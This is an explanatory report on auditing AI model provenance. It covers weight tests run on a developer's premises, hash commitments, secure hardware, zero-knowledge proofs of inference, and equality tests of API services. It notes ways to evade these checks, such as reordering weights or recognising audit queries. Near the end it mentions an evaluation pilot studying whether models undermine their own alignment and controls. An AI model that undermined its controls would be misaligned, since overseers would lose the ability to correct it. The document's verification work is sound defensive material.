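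### Testing on the developer's premises

The simplest solution is for the auditor to run the test on B's computers and leave with only the p-value. The exact weights test compares two models, so some of A's weights must be copied there too, but one matrix can be enough, as the comparison of StripedHyena with Mistral showed. In Llama 3.1-8B, the matrix *U* of a single layer has about 59 million entries, or 0.7% of the model, and nobody could run the model from that alone. The auditor should choose the layer only after both companies have fixed their weights, so that neither can prepare for the choice.

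The auditor has to trust that B's computer runs the test program unaltered and that the files are genuine. Running the model on fresh text would show that the files contain a working language model, but B could still have prepared a different model for the visit.

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, suggest depositing fingerprints with a trusted third party, which would compare them during a dispute and issue a binding verdict. They acknowledge that this creates a single point of failure. The third party would need to see the weights at least once, because otherwise B could deposit the fingerprint of some other model.

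### Committing in advance

A company can prevent later accusations of tampering by publishing a hash of its weights or training transcript. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits. Changing one number in the file changes the string completely, and finding a second file that produces the same string is practically impossible. The company keeps the file private. In a dispute, the auditor hashes the file and checks that the result matches the published string.

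This blocks two ways for a dishonest accuser to rig a test, provided the hash dates from before A had access to B's model. A can no longer reorder its model's units to match B's or sort its training passages by the probabilities that B's model gives them. The hash does not prove that the file is genuine. A could publish hashes of several invented transcripts and later reveal whichever one suited it, so the auditor should ask for one registered hash per training run.

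A developer can also commit to a whole transcript and later reveal only part of it. The developer hashes each entry separately, together with its position, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. To prove that a particular article was at position 40,112, the developer reveals that entry and the neighbouring hash at each level. A transcript with a billion entries has 30 levels, so the proof takes up less than a kilobyte.

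Kuditipudi and colleagues proposed a compromise for the training-order test, in which a developer discloses only the order of a harmless subset such as Wikipedia articles. People already assume that large models are trained on Wikipedia, so the disclosure reveals little. If the correlation with training order is the same, a million passages from the subset are as strong evidence as a million from the whole transcript. The auditor still has to trust that the developer shuffled the articles, and should use only articles from a single training phase.

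### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware hashes the program when it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in, which produces a signed statement called an attestation. For a provenance check, A and B could each send encrypted weights to such a machine. The program would compare the models, then output a p-value and the hashes of both weight files. An auditor who had reviewed the program could confirm from the attestation that the machine had run it.

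The auditor then has to trust the manufacturer and the protection against physical tampering, but not A or B. The technology is already used commercially to protect models while they run. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes Google's Private AI Compute, which gives a machine its working credentials only after checking its attestation, and mentions a similar scheme that Anthropic published with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025. Comparing two models is a different task, but it needs a much simpler program.

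### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation on secret data gave a certain result, without revealing the data. B could commit to its weights, calculate a fingerprint from them and publish the fingerprint with a proof that it did so correctly. Anyone could check the proof without having to trust B, the auditor or a chip manufacturer.

Xu and Sheng propose this for a fingerprint based on how a model refuses harmful requests. The method has four steps.

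1. Run about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts through the model, and record the hidden state at the last token in every layer.
2. For each layer, subtract the average state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, and rescale the difference to length 1.
3. Average these differences over the middle layers and rescale again. The result is the refusal vector.
4. Compare two models by the cosine similarity of their refusal vectors.

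With access to the weights, this method matched all 76 derivatives in the study to the correct one of six base families. Independently trained models had similarities below 0.1, so Xu and Sheng suggest treating anything above 0.2 as a match. They write that ordinary derivatives score above 0.80, but their detailed results show lower scores, all still above 0.2, for merged models (0.67 to 0.79) and for fine-tunes of the two Llama 3.1 models (0.68 and 0.73).

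For publication, they compress the vector into a string of 512 bits. Each bit records which side of a random plane the vector lies on, so similar vectors share most of their bits. For two vectors at an angle θ, a bit differs with probability θ/π, and the rescaled score is 1 − 2θ/π. A cosine similarity of 0.73 corresponds to an angle of 43 degrees and a score of about 0.52. Compression also lowers weak similarities. A pruned Llama model had cosine similarities of 0.29 to 0.34 with its relatives but scores of only 0.08 to 0.16, so a public comparison at the threshold of 0.2 would have missed these relationships.

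The refusal vector has one entry per coordinate of the hidden state, and the order of those coordinates is as arbitrary as that of the hidden units. If the entries average about zero, shuffling the coordinates of a vector with 4,096 entries gives similarities that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.016. A similarity of 0.73 is about 47 standard deviations above zero, so this fingerprint could support a p-value, unlike fingerprints that ignore order. Xu and Sheng do not explore this use. As with the exact test, a copier could evade the fingerprint by reordering the model's coordinates, and Xu and Sheng acknowledge that they did not test deliberate attacks. A zero-knowledge proof would not prevent this, since it only guarantees that B calculated the fingerprint correctly.

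Xu and Sheng have not built the proof and describe their framework as theoretical. The developers of HuRef had explored zero-knowledge proofs for their own fingerprint, but Xu and Sheng expect the refusal vector to need a smaller calculation. Until recently, such plans looked hopeless for large models because they required so much computation. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best zero-knowledge checks of a model's output were thousands of times slower than running the model.

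That figure is out of date. In November, Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a given reply. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that they tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. FlashProve handled about 110 tokens per second on one H100 processor. It used about 72 times as much processor time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load.

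At that speed, 10,000 prompts of 50 tokens would take about 76 minutes. FlashProve proves replies, not internal states, so it would need changes to prove a refusal vector. A 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights for every token might also take four times as long. Even so, proving a fingerprint for a large model now looks feasible with more engineering.

| Arrangement | What the auditor must trust | Largest demonstration | Cost |
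|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the developer's premises | The files and the computer | 70 billion parameters, with public weights on the researchers' own computers | Under a minute per model in one timing test of smaller models |
| Commitment in advance | That the original file was honest | 400 billion parameters (FlashProve) | 39 minutes on one processor |
| Secure hardware | The chip's manufacturer | Commercial services, for running models only | – |
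| Zero-knowledge proof | The program that checks the proof | 400 billion parameters, for replies only | 72–94 times normal running |
| Partial training order | That the order is genuine and random | 12 billion parameters, with the order of the full data | Roughly $26–179 in queries |

### Does the service run the weights that the auditor tested?

After a test on B's premises, the auditor still needs to know whether customers get the model that was tested. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) developed the MET test for this purpose in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor uses the weights B provided to generate a set of replies on B's premises, then compares them with replies from the service, so only text has to leave the premises.

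In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. For each prompt, they collected an average of ten replies of up to 50 tokens from each side, at temperature 1. The test then has three steps.

1. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
2. Add the average count for pairs within the first set to the average for pairs within the second, and subtract twice the average for pairs with one reply from each set.
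3. Mix the two sets, split them at random and recompute the result many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that score at least as high as the real one.

Suppose the given weights produce "the old bank" and "the old firm", and the service produces "a large bank" and "a large firm". The two replies in each set match at two positions. Pairs with one reply from each set match at one position or none, averaging 0.5. The statistic is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. The other two ways to split the four replies into pairs give 0 and −3, so the real split has the highest of the three values and the p-value is 1/3. With 250 replies on each side, the number of possible splits is practically unlimited.

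Counting matching positions is a crude measure, but it works better on small samples than checking whether whole replies are identical, because two long replies almost never match exactly. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had quantized or watermarked. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after just 42 training steps.

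Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial versions of four Llama models, from nine providers, in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. They found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two such results. Some versions were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different language model would have been.

A failed equality test does not rule out derivation. The service may be running a quantized copy of the tested weights, which would still be a derivative of the source. The test may also fail because the service uses a different system prompt or temperature, so the auditor should get these settings from B before running the test.

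A model can also pass the test without being identical to the reference. A harder version of the experiment compared letters instead of tokens, with Llama 3.1-8B as the reference. The test always detected OLMo 7B and GPT-4o mini as different, but it detected Llama 3-8B only 76% of the time. It detected a copy quantized to eight bits 7% of the time, barely above the false-positive rate. The auditor can raise the test's power by collecting more replies.

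### Queries that a provider can recognise

A provider that recognises an auditor's queries can answer them with one model and serve its customers another. Ten copies of the same prompt in quick succession are easy to spot, as are the strange strings that some fingerprinting methods use. The auditor can reduce the risk by using ordinary customer accounts, spreading queries over time and choosing prompts that resemble normal use.

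*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that sends each prompt to the service only once, so the provider sees no repetition. For each prompt, the auditor also generates, say, 100 replies from the given weights. The auditor scores all 101 replies using those weights, for example by their probability, and records the rank of the service's reply. If the service runs the same model, every rank from 1 to 101 is equally likely, so the ranks should spread evenly over several hundred different prompts. A cluster near either end is evidence of another model.

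Logprob tracking is cheaper but easier to recognise. The auditor sends a short prompt many times, records the probabilities of the first token and compares their averages with those from an earlier date or from the given weights. Averaging removes the small variations caused by the provider's hardware. The method can detect a slight change in the weights with very few tokens, but the service must return logprobs, and the identical one-token requests are easy to spot. It is therefore better for detecting an honest provider's unannounced updates than for catching a dishonest provider.

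A provider can also send only some of its traffic to a different model. The distance that Gao and colleagues' test measures scales with the square of that share, so if one reply in ten comes from the other model, the distance falls to a hundredth of its full value. The auditor would then need about a hundred times as many replies to detect the substitution.

### A proof with each reply

FlashProve avoids the problem of recognisable queries because the customer receives the proof. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the idea, in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each response. According to Pogorelec, the commitment is a 6.5-megabyte file that covers about 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes around 20 seconds on an ordinary processor.

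The proof can extend the result of a weights test to the public service, though it does not show where the committed model came from. The auditor would run the exact test once on B's premises and confirm that the commitment matches the tested weights. After that, any customer with a valid proof for a reply would know that the reply came from the model the auditor tested.

Proving every reply is expensive, at about $7.60 per million tokens if an H100 costs $3 an hour and proves 110 tokens per second. B could instead record all its replies and prove a random sample that the auditor chooses afterwards. If 5% of replies came from another model, a sample of 100 would miss all of them only 0.6% of the time. The proving software would have to reproduce each sampled reply exactly, which may be difficult if the normal servers round numbers differently.

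FlashProve is still a prototype. Its developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, but they do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match in every detail. The software that creates proofs has not been formally checked. An error in it could expose secret weights, but could not make a correct checking program accept a false proof.

*TOPLOC* offers a lighter check that also covers individual replies. With each reply, the provider sends a compact hash of the model's internal activations, designed to tolerate small rounding differences between machines. In the reported experiments, the check detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. Checking the hash requires running the same weights on the same text, so a customer could not do it alone, but an auditor with access to B's premises could.

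### What outside evaluators can see now

Two leading developers now admit outside evaluators to their offices, though for other purposes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". METR's task is to assess risks, and the announcement describes no provenance checks.

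Сизов (2026) writes in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in certain categories, including model architectures. This could affect a provenance finding, since reporting that two models match layer by layer reveals something about the architecture of both.

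METR's first major report under such terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Redaction would limit a provenance result less, because the auditor could publish a p-value and the hashes of the tested files without revealing any weights.

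OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four assessors (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) and describes their subject as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

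*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, gives detailed terms for six weeks of access to a handful of models, including their unedited reasoning, and to selected alignment evaluations. The terms do not mention provenance, and the list of what Transluce may see includes neither model weights nor the order of the training data. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

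Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with six people working at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls, and whether an observer could detect the relevant reasoning. None of the pilot's four areas concerns a model's origin.

These arrangements already address many of the practical needs of a provenance audit, such as secure workspaces, staff vetting and publication rules. But they are voluntary, and a company that had copied a model would have little reason to take part. Xu and Sheng therefore see their fingerprint mainly as a tool for regulators who can require temporary access to the weights, and for platforms that already hold them.
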